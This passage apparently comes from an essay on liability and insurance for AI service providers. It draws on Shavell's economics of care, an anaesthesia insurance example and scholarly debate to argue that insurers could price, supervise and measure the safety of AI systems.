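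Client claims also do little to prevent very large harms, because liability gives a provider no reason to prevent losses beyond its own assets. Shavell's remedies include minimum assets for companies in risky activities, safety regulation, criminal liability, and making a party with some control over the company pay as well. The last of these would make the model developer liable too, and it might respond by withdrawing, as the implant suppliers did.

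### Insurers as supervisors

Insurance weakens the argument for liability if the insurer can't see how careful the provider is. In the contract example, a provider has no reason to make checks if its insurer covers all losses and charges every provider the same premium. Shavell explains that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss. An insurer that can observe care can instead charge $500 per contract to a provider that makes no checks and $62.50 to one that makes three. The provider then chooses three, as it would if it paid for the errors itself.

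APSF's *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* describes an Alabama insurer that in 1990 began giving a 20% premium credit to anaesthetists who agreed to use the two monitors and document their use. A Colorado insurer issued guidelines without a discount and reported fewer claims and lower premiums. Claims against anaesthetists were becoming less severe nationally, so the Colorado figures don't show that the guidelines worked.

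Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers supervise their customers' safety. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often act as private regulators, while Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that their influence on safety is much more limited. One reason for doubt is that a strict insurer can lose customers to a lax one.

Insurers may find AI systems easier to supervise than doctors, because they can test a system before covering it. But accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, so an insurer that wants to prevent harm may have to make reviews before risky actions a condition of cover.

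Insurers could also settle much of the argument about whether liability makes AI systems safer. An insurer that covers several providers could compare the same model's error rate where the provider pays for mistakes and where it doesn't. It would have to test both groups on the same cases, because claims alone would miss errors that clients never notice.
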